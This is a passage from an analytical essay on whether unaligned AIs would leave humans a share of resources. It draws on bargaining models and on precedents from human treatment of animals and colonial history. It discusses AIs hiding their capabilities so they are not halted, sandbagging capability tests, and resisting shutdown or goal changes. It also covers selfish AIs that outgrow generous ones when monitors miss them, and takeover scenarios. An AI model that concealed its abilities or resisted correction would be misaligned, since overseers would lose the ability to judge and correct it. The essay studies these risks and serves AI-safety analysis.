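In this example, exchange can keep humans better off than before only while their help adds more than a tenth of the AI's output. A human whose work adds 5 percent still has something to sell, but selling it can't keep them better off than before. This is Mohseni's answer to the argument from comparative advantage.

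The AI's overall capability doesn't change the calculation. If it becomes a thousand times as productive, 5 percent of its output and the output it would lose by giving humans a tenth of the resources both grow a thousandfold. Greater capability hurts humans indirectly, by making the AI less dependent on them or better at bargaining.

An AI that depends completely on humans can still leave them badly off if it bargains hard. Suppose humans need 5 percent of resources to keep working and 10 percent to be as well off as before. If the AI can insist on its own terms, and humans would do even worse without a deal, it will give them 5 percent. When Mohseni tried thousands of combinations of assumptions, some mutually beneficial exchange was possible in 62 percent of them, but an AI that didn't care about humans agreed to an exchange in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges of assumptions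 he chose and are not probabilities.

Some very unequal biological partners stay together, such as cells and their mitochondria, the structures that supply most cells with energy. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary.

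### What competition does to the price of human help

In a world with many AIs, humans could ask them to bid against each other for their help. Mohseni finds that this raises the humans' share up to the full value of their help and no further. If human help adds 15 percent to an AI's output, rival AIs will bid up to 15 percent of resources, at which point the winner gains nothing from the deal. If it adds 5 percent, they will stop at 5 percent, and if it adds nothing, they won't bid, no matter how many AIs are competing.

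Competition among humans would weaken their bargaining position. If two towns can each supply all the copper an AI needs, they will undercut each other until the seller is no better off than it would have been without a deal, even if the AI can do nothing without copper. To get a good price, humans would have to sell jointly or control something that nobody else could supply.

Some humans might therefore keep their leverage much longer than others. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls something the AI needs, such as computing. The elite stays above the baseline without any goodwill from the AI until the AI could produce about 92 percent of its output alone. The rest of the population is already below the baseline when the AI could produce half, unless it cares about them a good deal. The two groups fare differently because Mohseni assumes that the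 rest are weaker bargainers and have more to lose from a conflict. With the elite's advantages, they would need no goodwill at that stage.

### Threats and promises

Humans can also get better terms by threatening to do damage. In the example where they need a tenth of all resources, a fully independent AI would still agree to leave them that much if fighting them would reduce its full output by more than a tenth. Suppose they could destroy power lines worth 200 units of output. The threat would work against an AI that makes 1,000 units, which would lose 20 percent, but not against one that makes 100,000, which would lose only 0.2 percent. The damage humans can threaten therefore has to grow with the AI's output for the threat to keep working.

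Punishment by other AIs would be a deterrent of the same kind, and it could grow stronger as the AIs did. Mohseni argues that if other AIs enforce laws that protect humans after humans have lost their leverage, the outcome depends on how much those AIs care about humans. Hanson, Assadi and Barnett would disagree, because in their accounts AIs enforce such laws to protect themselves. Mohseni's bargaining results mostly treat all AIs as a single party, so they don't settle this dispute. But they show that the fourth premise can't depend on trade forever. Once humans have nothing to sell and no effective threats, it depends entirely on the third premise, that other AIs would endanger an AI that wronged humans.

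Economic growth might make such protection easier. If AI made resources a thousand times as productive for humans, they would need only 0.1 percent of the total to be as well off as before. Even a small penalty might then deter an AI from taking that share. Mohseni replies that an AI indifferent to humans has no reason to keep them around just because they need few resources, and that technology can reduce their need for land, food and energy only so far. The calculation also covers only what humans need, though they will start out owning nearly everything. A penalty just large enough to protect the last 0.1 percent would be far too small to protect the rest, so humans could live comfortably and still lose almost all their property.

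Humans might do better to settle the terms while they still have leverage. In another of Mohseni's models, humans can halt the change to a more capable and independent AI. They halt if they expect the later agreement to be worse for them than the present one, even when both sides could have gained by going on. The AI could prevent this by committing in advance to leave humans a larger share, but that promise would have to be enforced against an AI that may later be able to outthink the enforcer. In one of his numerical examples, an AI that doesn't care about humans can't make such a promise, and humans halt wastefully in 65 percent of the cases he tried.

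Humans would also need to know when their leverage was about to end. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whatever its goals are. In his model, all highly capable AIs do so if they lose little enough by hiding and are not too common. Researchers can already get language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests.

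### Selection among AIs

AIs may choose how much to leave humans, but competition could also change which AIs exist. Mohseni considers two variants of an AI, one that leaves humans a share of resources and one that leaves them nothing. Each grows in proportion to what it keeps. A generous variant that gives up a tenth keeps 0.90 of every unit, while the selfish one keeps the whole unit minus any expected penalty.

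Suppose that the generous variant leaves 10 percent of its resources to humans each round and the selfish variant leaves nothing. If monitors catch the selfish variant 30 percent of the time and take half of its resources when they do, it keeps 85 percent on average, less than the generous variant's 90 percent, and dies out. If they catch it only 10 percent of the time, it keeps 95 percent on average and spreads. Starting with 1 percent of all resources, it would have half of them after about 85 rounds. The selfish variant spreads whenever its expected penalty is less than the share that the generous one leaves to humans.

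Mohseni calls the generous variant aligned because, in his model, it leaves humans a share out of concern for them. But an unaligned AI that leaves humans the same share to protect its reputation gives up just as much, and AIs that don't leave that share will grow faster unless they are punished often enough. A norm of leaving humans a share has to benefit the AIs that follow it for a very long time, since even a small disadvantage accumulates.

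The penalty might come from developers who retire the selfish variant or customers who abandon it, rather than from a court. The penalty becomes less reliable if the monitors are themselves AIs of the two kinds and the selfish ones don't report anyone. Monitors that catch 30 percent of offenders at first then catch fewer as the selfish variant spreads. If the penalty is half the offender's resources, selfish AIs in this example die out when they hold less than a third of the resources and take over when they hold more.

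A minority of AIs that cared about humans might not be enough to protect them either. In another version of the model, several AIs can each give resources to humans, but each would rather the others did the giving. The more generous AIs grow more slowly because they give more away. If even one AI with resources cares too little, humans' share eventually falls until they are no better off than before AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hoped that a critical mass of aligned AIs might protect humanity, but under these assumptions that critical mass would shrink over time.

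These results depend on the assumption that AIs that keep more resources grow at the expense of those that keep fewer. This is plausible for AIs that copy themselves onto every computer they can afford. It would be less true if developers or courts controlled how many copies of each AI could run, because an AI then couldn't use extra resources to make more copies of itself.

### Could AIs just leave humans alone?

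Barnett has argued that an AI that doesn't need humans may have no reason to harm them either. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans, they lose nothing when bargaining fails, because they can go on living as they did before AI.

Whether an AI would want resources that humans hold depends on its goals. An AI whose goal is to compute exactly one trillion digits of pi can stop when it has them, and it might never need anyone's farmland. One whose goal is to compute as many digits as possible could always use more land for solar panels. Mohseni calls such goals insatiable and accepts that AIs may not have them. He adds that even a modest goal can cause conflict if humans want to be able to correct the AI. The AI might leave humans their houses but still resist being shut down or given a new goal, because either would prevent it from achieving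 its original one.

An AI can also harm humans without attacking them. It might outbid them for land and energy, or poison a river while making paperclips. Thompson suggests that humans could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit this damage, and notes that they would be willing to pay more to prevent worse damage. But their willingness to pay doesn't help if they have nothing the AI wants, and a self-sufficient AI has little use for their money unless it can spend it on something from another AI.

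In a multipolar world, humans are safe only if every AI leaves them alone or the others stop those that don't. Small chances add up, as in Filan's example of a first expropriation. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 95 percent chance of being content to ignore humans, the probability that all of them will do so is about 0.6 percent.

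## How humans treat animals, as evidence

Many people use humans' treatment of animals as evidence of how superintelligent AIs would treat humans, because humans are far more capable than other animals. Humans compete with each other, sometimes violently, and keep rules about property because they would be poorer without them. They have never extended those rules to animals. A company that cuts down a forest owes nothing to the bears that live there. If AIs stood in the same relation to humans as humans do to animals, they would keep rules among themselves and not extend them to humans.

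This evidence bears most directly on the third premise, which is that an AI would endanger itself among the other AIs if it broke the rules in its treatment of humans. Humans have taken what they liked from animals for thousands of years without making their own property less secure. A society can therefore have reliable property rules that don't protect a huge class of helpless beings.

### Farm animals and pets

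Farm animals are very useful to humans, which has made them numerous but has not given them any standing. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, reports that humans slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, more than ten for every person alive. Most were chickens. The number rose by about 1.85 percent that year, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. The count leaves out fish, which the UN measures by weight. Such totals also omit the male chicks that the egg industry kills, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. Green Queen reports an estimate that 74 percent of farmed land animals, about 23 billion at any given time, are on factory farms.

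Judged only by survival, chickens are doing very well. An AI that needed human labour might similarly keep billions of humans alive, but house them as cheaply as possible and kill them when their work was no longer worth the expense. Like Thompson's patient slave owner, poultry farmers spend money on their birds when doing so raises profits, but giving each bird more space often doesn't.

Pets live much better, but the law still treats them largely as their owners' property. Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice* describes a 2018 case in which lawyers for the city of Detroit argued that unlicensed dogs were contraband, so an owner couldn't sue the police for shooting one. A federal appeals court rejected this, comparing the dogs to unlicensed cars and guns, which the police also can't destroy on the spot. The ruling made dogs safer, but its reasoning doesn't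 extend to strays because it rests on the owners' interest in their dogs.

Laws against cruelty protect strays, and many people would avoid a man who beat his dog. In both cases, third parties punish someone for harming a victim that can't retaliate, as the third premise requires. But the same people will willingly do business with a pig farmer. Dogs get this protection mainly because humans are fond of them. *If Anyone Builds It* says more generally that animals have only the legal protections that suit human values and taste, such as the limited laws that protect pets and ecosystems.

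Assadi told Filan that he wouldn't rely much on the example of dogs, because people have an intrinsic love of them. He thinks AIs will probably have a similar love of humans, at least at first, but he leaves this out of his argument. The hypothesis concerns unaligned AIs, so an argument for it can't rely on such love either.

Moral arguments have the same limitation. Sebo argues in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* that the law should treat insects and AI systems as legal persons, partly because we are uncertain whether they matter morally. This argument could persuade someone who worries about wronging an ant, but an unaligned AI would not worry about wronging humans.

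### Horses and mules after the tractor

Horses and mules show what can happen to useful animals when machines become cheaper. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that their number on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1958, fewer than 3.4 million were left (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*), a fall of about 87 percent. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, when, as Southeast AgNet (2026) reports, they outnumbered the 4.1 million remaining horses and mules.

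Farmers replaced horses and mules with tractors even though the animals could pull a plough as well as before. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South, which found that for certain operations a tractor cut operating expenses per acre by up to half compared with a mule. Feeding a mature farm horse also took the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and farmers wanted that land for other things. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the cropland used to feed horses and mules fell from about 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and that farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for humans. An AI might similarly weigh a human worker's usefulness against other uses for the land that feeds them.

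The change took decades, and horses kept some niche jobs for a long time. In 1956, about a third of American farms still used horses or mules for at least one day of farm work a year, but Csorba found that about two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days. Humans might similarly remain the best choice for a few small tasks long after those tasks stopped paying enough to feed them.

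Many of the horses and mules that people no longer needed became pet food. Between 1948 and 1958, federally inspected plants slaughtered about 2.7 million of them for animal food, equal to about 40 percent of the decline in their numbers on farms, up from 6 percent in 1940. Most of the meat went to dogs and cats, which people loved and kept as pets.

Affection also helped some horses. The United States had about 5.3 million horses and other equines, on and off farms, in 1999, long after it had stopped needing them for ploughing. But the number of mules, which people had kept mostly for work, fell from nearly 6 million in 1925 to 28,000 in 2007, according to HistoryNet. Mules are also nearly always sterile, so people have to mate donkeys with horses to produce more.

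Hanson notes that horses, unlike humans, couldn't own anything. If they had securely owned enough land to live on, tractors could have replaced their labor without threatening them. The comparison therefore shows how badly humans could do if they lost both their work and their property, but not whether AIs would take the property.

### Chimpanzees, dodos and jellyfish

Chimpanzees have a social order. They know their relatives, do each other favours, remember which individuals not to trust, and fight other groups for territory. Humans are not part of this order and don't recognise its borders. A logging company clears a valley regardless of which group of chimpanzees held it. Humans value chimpanzees and spend some money helping them, but have still pushed them into small patches of habitat.

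The dodo, a flightless bird on the island of Mauritius, went extinct. Sailors killed some dodos for food, but the rats and pigs that came with the ships probably did more harm by eating their eggs. Nobody valued the dodo's survival enough to keep pigs off the island, so it could die out without anyone wanting it gone. The same could happen to humans if AIs, for example, diverted a river to cool their computers.

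The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that power-seeking AI can be expected to cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. Its response to such examples is that humans leave most species alone. A diver who sees a jellyfish swims away because that is easier than trying to exterminate jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. The essay argues that catastrophes make up a small share of relations between species, and that greater power doesn't change this by itself because it makes it easier both to avoid a weaker party and to destroy it.

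But the share of species that humans ignore is a poor guide to humans' odds. Humans can ignore plankton because plankton rarely have anything humans want. Humans live on farmland and around ports, mines and power stations, which are among the first things an AI might want. Animals that live where humans want to build or farm have done much worse than plankton. The essay accepts that human indifference has badly harmed many rainforest species.

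Humans could also threaten AIs in a way that no animal could threaten humans. Filan thinks the main reason early AIs would want to kill humans is that humans might stop them or build rival AIs. Assadi replies that giving AIs property rights changes that incentive. Even so, jellyfish could never build a competitor to humanity, and humans might have been more wary of them if they could have.

### Why humans don't trade with ants

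Humans don't trade with ants, and people sometimes cite this as a reason to doubt that AIs will trade with humans. Grace (2023), in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, mostly rejects the usual reasoning, which is that ants have nothing humans want and that humans could just take it if they did. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, deliver glue to small cracks, check walls for smoke and chase other insects off crops. Humans can't get most of this by force, because all they can do to ants is kill them and take their crumbs.

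Grace also estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 if the ants accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She bases their work rate on a colony of meat ants, which might strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than 50 grams, so the colony could clean it for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

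Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what needs doing or that they would be rewarded for it. Ants may also lack the concept of a deal, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Even so, if people could tell the ants in their kitchen that leaving would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. AIs will be able to talk to humans, so Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trade with ants won't exist between AIs and humans.

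Filan suggested to Assadi that an AI might see humans much as humans see ants, because the tasks worth paying for would involve concepts that humans can't grasp. Grace answers a similar objection by arguing that productive trade doesn't require sharing all of the more intelligent party's concepts. Humans could make a deal with ants just by conveying "go over there and we won't kill you".

That message is also a threat, so if ants could understand it, people could clear their kitchens without providing any honey. Communication makes a weak party easier to coerce as well as to employ. Horses understand commands well enough to plough a field, and humans have used this to put them to work rather than to negotiate with them. But horses can't ask for better terms or agree to a contract, as humans can. Communication makes trade possible, but whether the stronger party chooses trade over force depends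 on which uses fewer of its resources.

Ants can also do many things that humans can't, whereas Grace accepts that humans may eventually have no such abilities to offer AIs. She wonders whether AIs will want to trade with ants for longer than with humans, since AIs could probably work out how to talk to ants. She expects that humans might keep some niche uses for a while, and notes that even an unskilled creature can sometimes be useful by moving out of the way. An AI would have reason to pay a creature to move only if it couldn't move the creature itself for less.

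### Bees and monkeys

The forum essay offers bees as a more hopeful comparison. It imagines bee intellectuals in 10,000 BC who worry that humans will one day be powerful enough to wipe bees out. Humans did gain that power, but they also learned that bees pollinate crops, which gave them a selfish reason to protect bees. The essay suggests that AIs might similarly find humans useful, or spare them in case they turn out to be useful later.

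The bees' safety depends on how expensive they are to replace. If a cheap machine could pollinate an orchard, a fruit grower would have no more reason to protect them than a wheat farmer had to keep horses after buying a tractor. The beekeeper alone decides how much honey to take, and leaves the colony enough to survive because a dead colony makes no honey next year.

The essay's other example is the gelada monkeys of Ethiopia, which let wolves roam near their young. The young would be easy prey, but the wolves leave them alone. The leading hypothesis is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. This arrangement lasts without language, law or affection, which is encouraging. But like the bees' safety, it depends on what each side gets from the other, and nothing suggests that wolves punish a wolf that eats a young monkey. The essay also notes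 that wolves and monkeys are fairly close in power.

### Pigs and the fear of being next

Filan points out that Assadi's argument about the fear of being next already applies to humans. Humans expect AIs to become more capable than they are, so by that argument they should stop killing pigs to avoid setting an example that AIs might follow, but they haven't stopped.

Assadi first replies that animals themselves don't follow a norm against killing. Pigs and cattle sometimes kill people, and chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs. If animals did have such a norm, he thinks it more plausible that many humans would be vegetarian. Filan answers that Assadi's argument depends on the strong fearing someone stronger, not on the victims reciprocating.

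Assadi also thinks that human preferences about pigs are unusually bad for pigs. People want to eat pigs in particular, because almost nothing else in the universe is as good to eat. An AI that wanted matter for paperclips would have no special interest in human bodies, which contain a tiny fraction of the matter that humans control, so it would be less likely to kill people for their bodies. But humans also need things outside their bodies to stay alive, as Filan notes, so an AI that took only the farmland would still starve them.

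His best reply is that most people have never considered how AIs might one day treat them, whereas every AI will know that better AIs are coming. He wondered whether he should go back to being vegetarian. But Filan observes that most people who work on AI risk have thought about it a great deal and still aren't vegetarian.

How humans treat animals is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person who gives up pork has almost no influence on what AIs do decades later. AIs that dealt with each other every day could see sooner whether robbing humans had made the others nervous. But an AI's restraint could also have little effect if it expects the others to rob humans anyway, and it would give something up by holding back. For restraint to last, the AIs would therefore have to punish those that rob humans. Humans who worry about AI don't do the equivalent, which would be to shun people who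 eat pork.

### What the cases predict for humans

Each case matches a different part of the scale of outcomes.

| Animals | Nearest outcome for humans | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs and chickens | Expendable as individuals, though the species survives | AIs want something that humans produce |
| Dogs | Kept as pets are kept | A particular AI wants humans around |
| Protected species | Second-class treatment | Enough AIs want humans to survive that they make rules about it |
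| Chimpanzees | Ignored, in a shrinking area | AIs have no use yet for the land that is left |
| Dodos | Ignored, then wiped out by side effects | AIs' projects damage something humans need |
| Horses and mules | Expendable once machines are cheaper | Humans lose their work and own nothing |
| Bees and gelada monkeys | Safe while useful, then expendable | Humans offer something that is costly to replace |

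None of the cases suggests that the AIs would treat humans as equals. Even dogs, which people treat about as well as any animal, are far from equal to humans. Killing a neighbour's dog may lead to a fine rather than the decades in prison that killing the neighbour could bring.

The table may also be too optimistic, because several of the better outcomes depend on affection. Without it, dogs, saddle horses and the chimpanzees in reserves would lose most of their protection. Bees would still be safe as long as they were useful, and so would the monkeys, whose arrangement with the wolves never depended on affection. An unaligned AI might want humans around for some odd reason, but it wouldn't care how they felt about it.

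Animals also benefit by accident from what humans need for themselves. Humans breathe the air and drink the water, so they have a selfish reason to limit some pollution, which also helps otters and sparrows. AIs need neither clean air nor drinking water. Oxygen corrodes metal, and if their factories ran better without it, AIs would have no reason of their own to keep any in the atmosphere.

Humans are the stronger party in all of these cases except the monkeys and wolves, so the number of species in the table makes the evidence look broader than it is. A human peculiarity, such as a taste for meat, affects many of the cases at once. AIs without that peculiarity might behave quite differently, for better or worse.

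The most important difference in humans' favour is that, unlike animals, they can take part in a legal system by signing contracts, keeping promises and reporting theft. The law already recognises some parties that aren't human, such as corporations, which can own property and sue. A human who couldn't follow the AIs' markets could hire an AI to invest for him, which no chimpanzee could do with a human. He would still need that AI to be loyal, or other AIs to punish it if it kept the money.

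Humans also wrote the law that AIs would enter. Assadi expects AIs to work within human property systems for a while, and to still be bound by whatever those systems have become once human labour is obsolete. Humans never grew rich under laws made by animals, so their treatment of animals can't show how hard it would be for AIs to take away rights that humans already had.

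## How colonial powers treated weaker peoples

Animals can't sign treaties, so their treatment doesn't show what happens to weaker parties who can. Colonial history is a closer test of whether rules among rivals tend to spread to the weak. For several centuries, European powers competed for territory and kept rules among themselves while dealing with peoples who could negotiate, trade and keep promises.

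Daniel Kokotajlo thinks colonial powers did not treat weaker peoples as equals. In *Linkpost*, a LessWrong discussion of an essay by Hanson from June 2022, he reposted a comment he had written three years earlier, in which he imagines a Native American prophet who reasons as Hanson does. The prophet tells his tribe that it will benefit from whatever laws the Europeans use to keep the peace among themselves, so it should register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power. Kokotajlo says the prophet would have been "disastrously wrong", because the Europeans fought each other constantly and still divided much of the world between them, often cutting out the native allies who had helped them. He expects rival AIs to do the same to humans.

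Assadi thinks people often exaggerate how much conquerors took. The British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and even the Mongols and the conquistadors did not seize everything that conquered peoples owned. He also thinks conquerors took more where the gap in sophistication was wider, which would be a bad sign for humans among superintelligent AIs.

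Both could be right. A people that loses two-thirds of its land and all say over its laws still has a lot of property, but its colonizers have not treated it as an equal.

### The rules for dividing Africa

The Berlin Conference, which fourteen states attended from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885, produced an unusually explicit set of rules among colonial powers. According to *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, a page from the archive of the German Foreign Office, the states' aim was free trade and shipping in the Congo basin. No African state took part, and the powers refused the Sultan of Zanzibar's request to send a representative.

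The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* bound its signatories to try mediation before going to war over land in the region. Foreigners of any nationality could buy property there and expect protection for it. A power that took new territory on the African coast had to notify the other signatories so that they could protest.

In the Act, the powers also promised to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", improve their living conditions and help suppress slavery. They promised Africans the same freedom of conscience as foreigners and the same tolls on new roads and railways.

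But Africans had no way to enforce these promises. A government that objected to an annexation could protest to the government responsible. A trader wronged by an official of the commission that was to manage shipping on the Congo could complain through his country's consul, but an African whose state the powers didn't recognise had no consul. An article reproduced in Afrolegends' *The Berlin Conference 1884* (2017) also let the signatories change the rules by mutual agreement, without any African's consent.

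Even treaties with African rulers mainly served the Europeans' dealings with each other. Under the principle of "effective occupation", a power could support its claim to a territory by showing that it had treaties with local leaders, flew its flag there and kept order. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that the principle sometimes settled disputes over colonial boundaries. France could show the British a treaty it had signed with a chief, but the chief had no court in which to enforce it against France.

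The colonial powers mostly avoided war with each other. Britain and France came close in 1898, when their troops met at Fashoda on the Nile, but France withdrew and they agreed on a boundary the following year. Historians caution that the Berlin Conference drew few borders and that most came from later deals between pairs of powers. Some of these deals used African land to settle quarrels elsewhere. For example, Germany supported Britain's occupation of Egypt, and Britain accepted German colonies in Africa in return. Neither had to give up anything of its own, and AIs could similarly settle their disputes by dividing what belonged to humans.

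The promises to Africans did not protect the people of the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium took as his personal colony. His agents and their soldiers forced villagers to collect wild rubber, taking hostages and killing people who resisted. Nobody counted the dead, but many estimates run into the millions. In 1903 the British House of Commons asked the government to consult the other signatories about the abuses, and in 1908 Leopold had to hand the colony over to the Belgian state.

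So outsiders did punish a ruler for mistreating people who could not punish him themselves, as the third premise requires. But it took 23 years, and much of the pressure came from missionaries and campaigners moved by conscience. British merchants also complained, because Leopold's monopolies shut them out of trade that the Act had promised them. Unaligned AIs might likewise object to losing trade, but they wouldn't be troubled by the mistreatment itself.

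### Rivals that combined, and rivals that didn't need to

Kokotajlo also mentions the Boxer Rebellion, in which Chinese rebels, supported by the imperial court, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing in 1900. Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States sent troops, who captured the city in August. The next year the powers made China agree to pay 450 million taels of silver over 39 years, about one tael for every Chinese subject. Japan and Russia went to war over Manchuria and Korea in 1904, and in the First World War Germany and Austria-Hungary fought the other six.

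Eight powers acted together against a weaker country despite their deep rivalry. But the siege threatened the citizens of all eight, so the episode is poor evidence that rivals will combine against someone who has left them alone. China also kept its emperor and most of its territory, partly because no power wanted another to get the largest share.

This kind of jealousy had helped China before, but only briefly. After Japan won the Liaodong Peninsula from China in 1895, Russia, Germany and France made Japan give it back in return for a larger payment from China. The three powers objected to Japan having the peninsula but were not committed to China keeping it, and three years later Russia took a lease on its tip.

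Conquerors could also succeed without peace among themselves. In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, Kokotajlo points out that the conquistadors fought each other during their conquests. In 1520 Hernán Cortés interrupted his campaign against the Aztecs to fight a larger Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. He won and recruited the defeated soldiers. In Peru, the Pizarro brothers executed Francisco Pizarro's former partner Diego de Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's followers murdered Francisco in 1541. Spain still kept control of both Mexico and Peru. AIs that trusted each other as little as these men did might fail to keep norms even among themselves, and humans could still lose everything.

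### The Cherokees and the Tasmanians

Hanson wants humans and AIs to share institutions, and Assadi wants them to share a system of property. The Cherokees of the American Southeast shared much of both with their neighbours. They had signed treaties with the United States since 1785. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, a newspaper, prosperous farms and, among the rich, plantations worked by slaves. Several hundred had fought under Andrew Jackson in 1814.

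Assadi contrasts two American policies towards Native Americans. In the gentler one, Thomas Jefferson wanted them to give up hunting for modern farming, which needs far less land, so that the United States could take most of their land without harming them. Assadi thinks this worked well for the Cherokees. Even under this policy, nobody proposed that white Georgians should farm more intensively to make room for Cherokees.

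President Jackson abandoned Jefferson's policy. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land away in a lottery. A small Cherokee faction signed a removal treaty in 1835 against the elected chief's wishes, and the Senate approved it by one vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the Cherokees who had stayed. About 16,000 people went west, and by the usual estimate 4,000 died.

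Assadi blames Cherokee removal on racist ideology and the lack of police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that removal harmed even the United States, because other tribes found it harder to take American offers seriously and the Indian Wars got worse. His argument has some merit, since the Seminoles of Florida resisted removal for seven years in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers.

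But these consequences came from Native nations that could still fight. Assadi's argument about AIs implies that the robbers' own neighbours would also start to fear for their property. There is little sign of this in Georgia. Tens of thousands of white Georgians entered the lottery for Cherokee land, and they evidently trusted the state to respect the titles it was handing out. They didn't expect the state to take their land too, because they weren't Cherokees.

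The federal government signed treaties but had too few police to stop every settler who wanted a farm. By the time it had to choose between evicting these settlers and breaking its promises, the settlers could vote. Similarly, even if the leading AIs meant to keep their promises to humans, they would have to spend resources on stopping thousands of lesser AIs from encroaching.

Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly rational. Britain settled the island in 1803, partly to keep the French out, so rivalry between empires hastened the takeover. The settlers wanted the grasslands for sheep and had convicts to do the work. The fighting was worst from the mid-1820s to 1832, when Aboriginal Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists and lost far more of their own people. About 200 survivors, from a population that had numbered several thousand, went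 into exile on Flinders Island, and only 47 of them were left by 1847.

In the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled among the Aboriginal Tasmanians and talked most of the survivors into leaving. The colonists could have bargained with them earlier, but all they wanted from the Tasmanians was for them to be gone. So the lack of Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with, which Assadi says made negotiation impossible, can't be the whole explanation. Assadi also writes that the Tasmanians died out, but Aboriginal Tasmanians live on the island today, many of them descended from women who lived with sealers on nearby islands.

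### When rivalry protected the weaker side

The Iroquois, a confederacy of five and later six nations in what is now New York State, did fairly well out of European rivalry. In 1701 they made peace with the French at Montreal and renewed their friendship with the English at Albany. For about sixty years, each empire gave them gifts and good trade terms because it feared they would join the other. They had this leverage because both empires wanted their warriors and they were able to change sides.

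European law gave the Iroquois a lower status than this suggests. In the Treaty of Utrecht (1713), Britain and France classed the Iroquois (the Five Nations) as subject to Britain without consulting them, and France promised not to harass them. A French attack on the Iroquois would therefore have wronged the British. Legally, this resembles the position of a pet, although in practice the Iroquois were far more independent.

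The Six Nations' advantage shrank once France gave up Canada in 1763. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back gifts to Native peoples, since the French could no longer offer better ones. The Senecas, one of the Six Nations, joined other peoples in attacking British forts, and later that year Britain banned settlement west of the Appalachians. Native resistance and the cost of frontier wars had led Britain to grant some protection that the balance of power no longer provided, but the ban did not keep settlers out for long.

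During the American Revolution, the Iroquois confederacy split between the two sides. When Britain made peace in 1783, it gave up its claim to the land as far west as the Mississippi without mentioning the Native nations that had fought on its side. The Oneidas, who had fought for the Americans, did little better. A 1788 agreement with New York left them about 300,000 acres, and by 1920 those who remained in the state held 32 acres. Further south, the Cherokees also lost their land after the rival empires had gone. Spain handed Florida to the United States in 1821, nine years before the Indian Removal Act.

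Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its territory east of the Mekong. In 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into the central river basin, the heart of Siam, without the other's consent. Siam was not a party to the agreement.

An example with invented numbers shows why two empires might leave such a country alone. Suppose central Siam would yield 10 units a year to whoever governed it, and a common frontier would cost each empire 6 a year in extra garrisons. If they divided it equally, each would get 5 − 6 = −1, so both would prefer to leave it as a buffer. If they came to trust each other and the frontier cost each only 3, each would gain 2 by dividing the country.

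Siam lost more land after Britain and France settled their main colonial disputes in 1904. It ceded three western Cambodian provinces to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. Its centre stayed independent, partly because its kings reformed the government and bargained skilfully. But even while independent, Siam was not treated as an equal. Under an 1855 treaty, it could not try British subjects in its own courts or set most import duties above 3 percent, while Britain accepted no such limits at home. Siam did not fully escape such arrangements until the late 1930s.

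A buffer is useful to powers that distrust each other, so the better AIs can check each other's intentions, the less reason they have to leave humans between them. Human territory might also be a worse buffer than sensors or an empty strip of desert.

Rivalry could also make the powers overlook an attack on a weaker state. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 and joined the League of Nations in 1923, which gave it the same formal protection against aggression as other members. Italy invaded again in 1935. The League imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships, partly because Britain and France wanted Italy's support against Germany. The League lifted the sanctions in 1936, after Italy had won. Britain fought for Ethiopia only once Britain itself was at war with Italy, and in 1941 British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out.

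### Land, labour and taxes

How weaker peoples fared depended heavily on what the conquerors wanted. In the 1500s the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque won battles around the Indian Ocean, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers. According to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, he set out to hold strategic ports, not to conquer whole empires. An empire could survive losing a harbour, but peoples who lived on land that settlers wanted to farm could not carry on as before.

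| People | What the stronger side mainly wanted | Could it do without them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian princes | Order and military support | Only at great expense | They kept their thrones under British supervision |
| Gold Coast farmers | Export crops | Hardly | They kept most of their land but did not govern the colony |
| Congolese villagers | Wild rubber | No, but it could force them to collect it | Forced labour and mass death |
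| Cherokees | Farmland | Yes | Exile |
| Tasmanians | Pasture | Yes | Exile and near-destruction |

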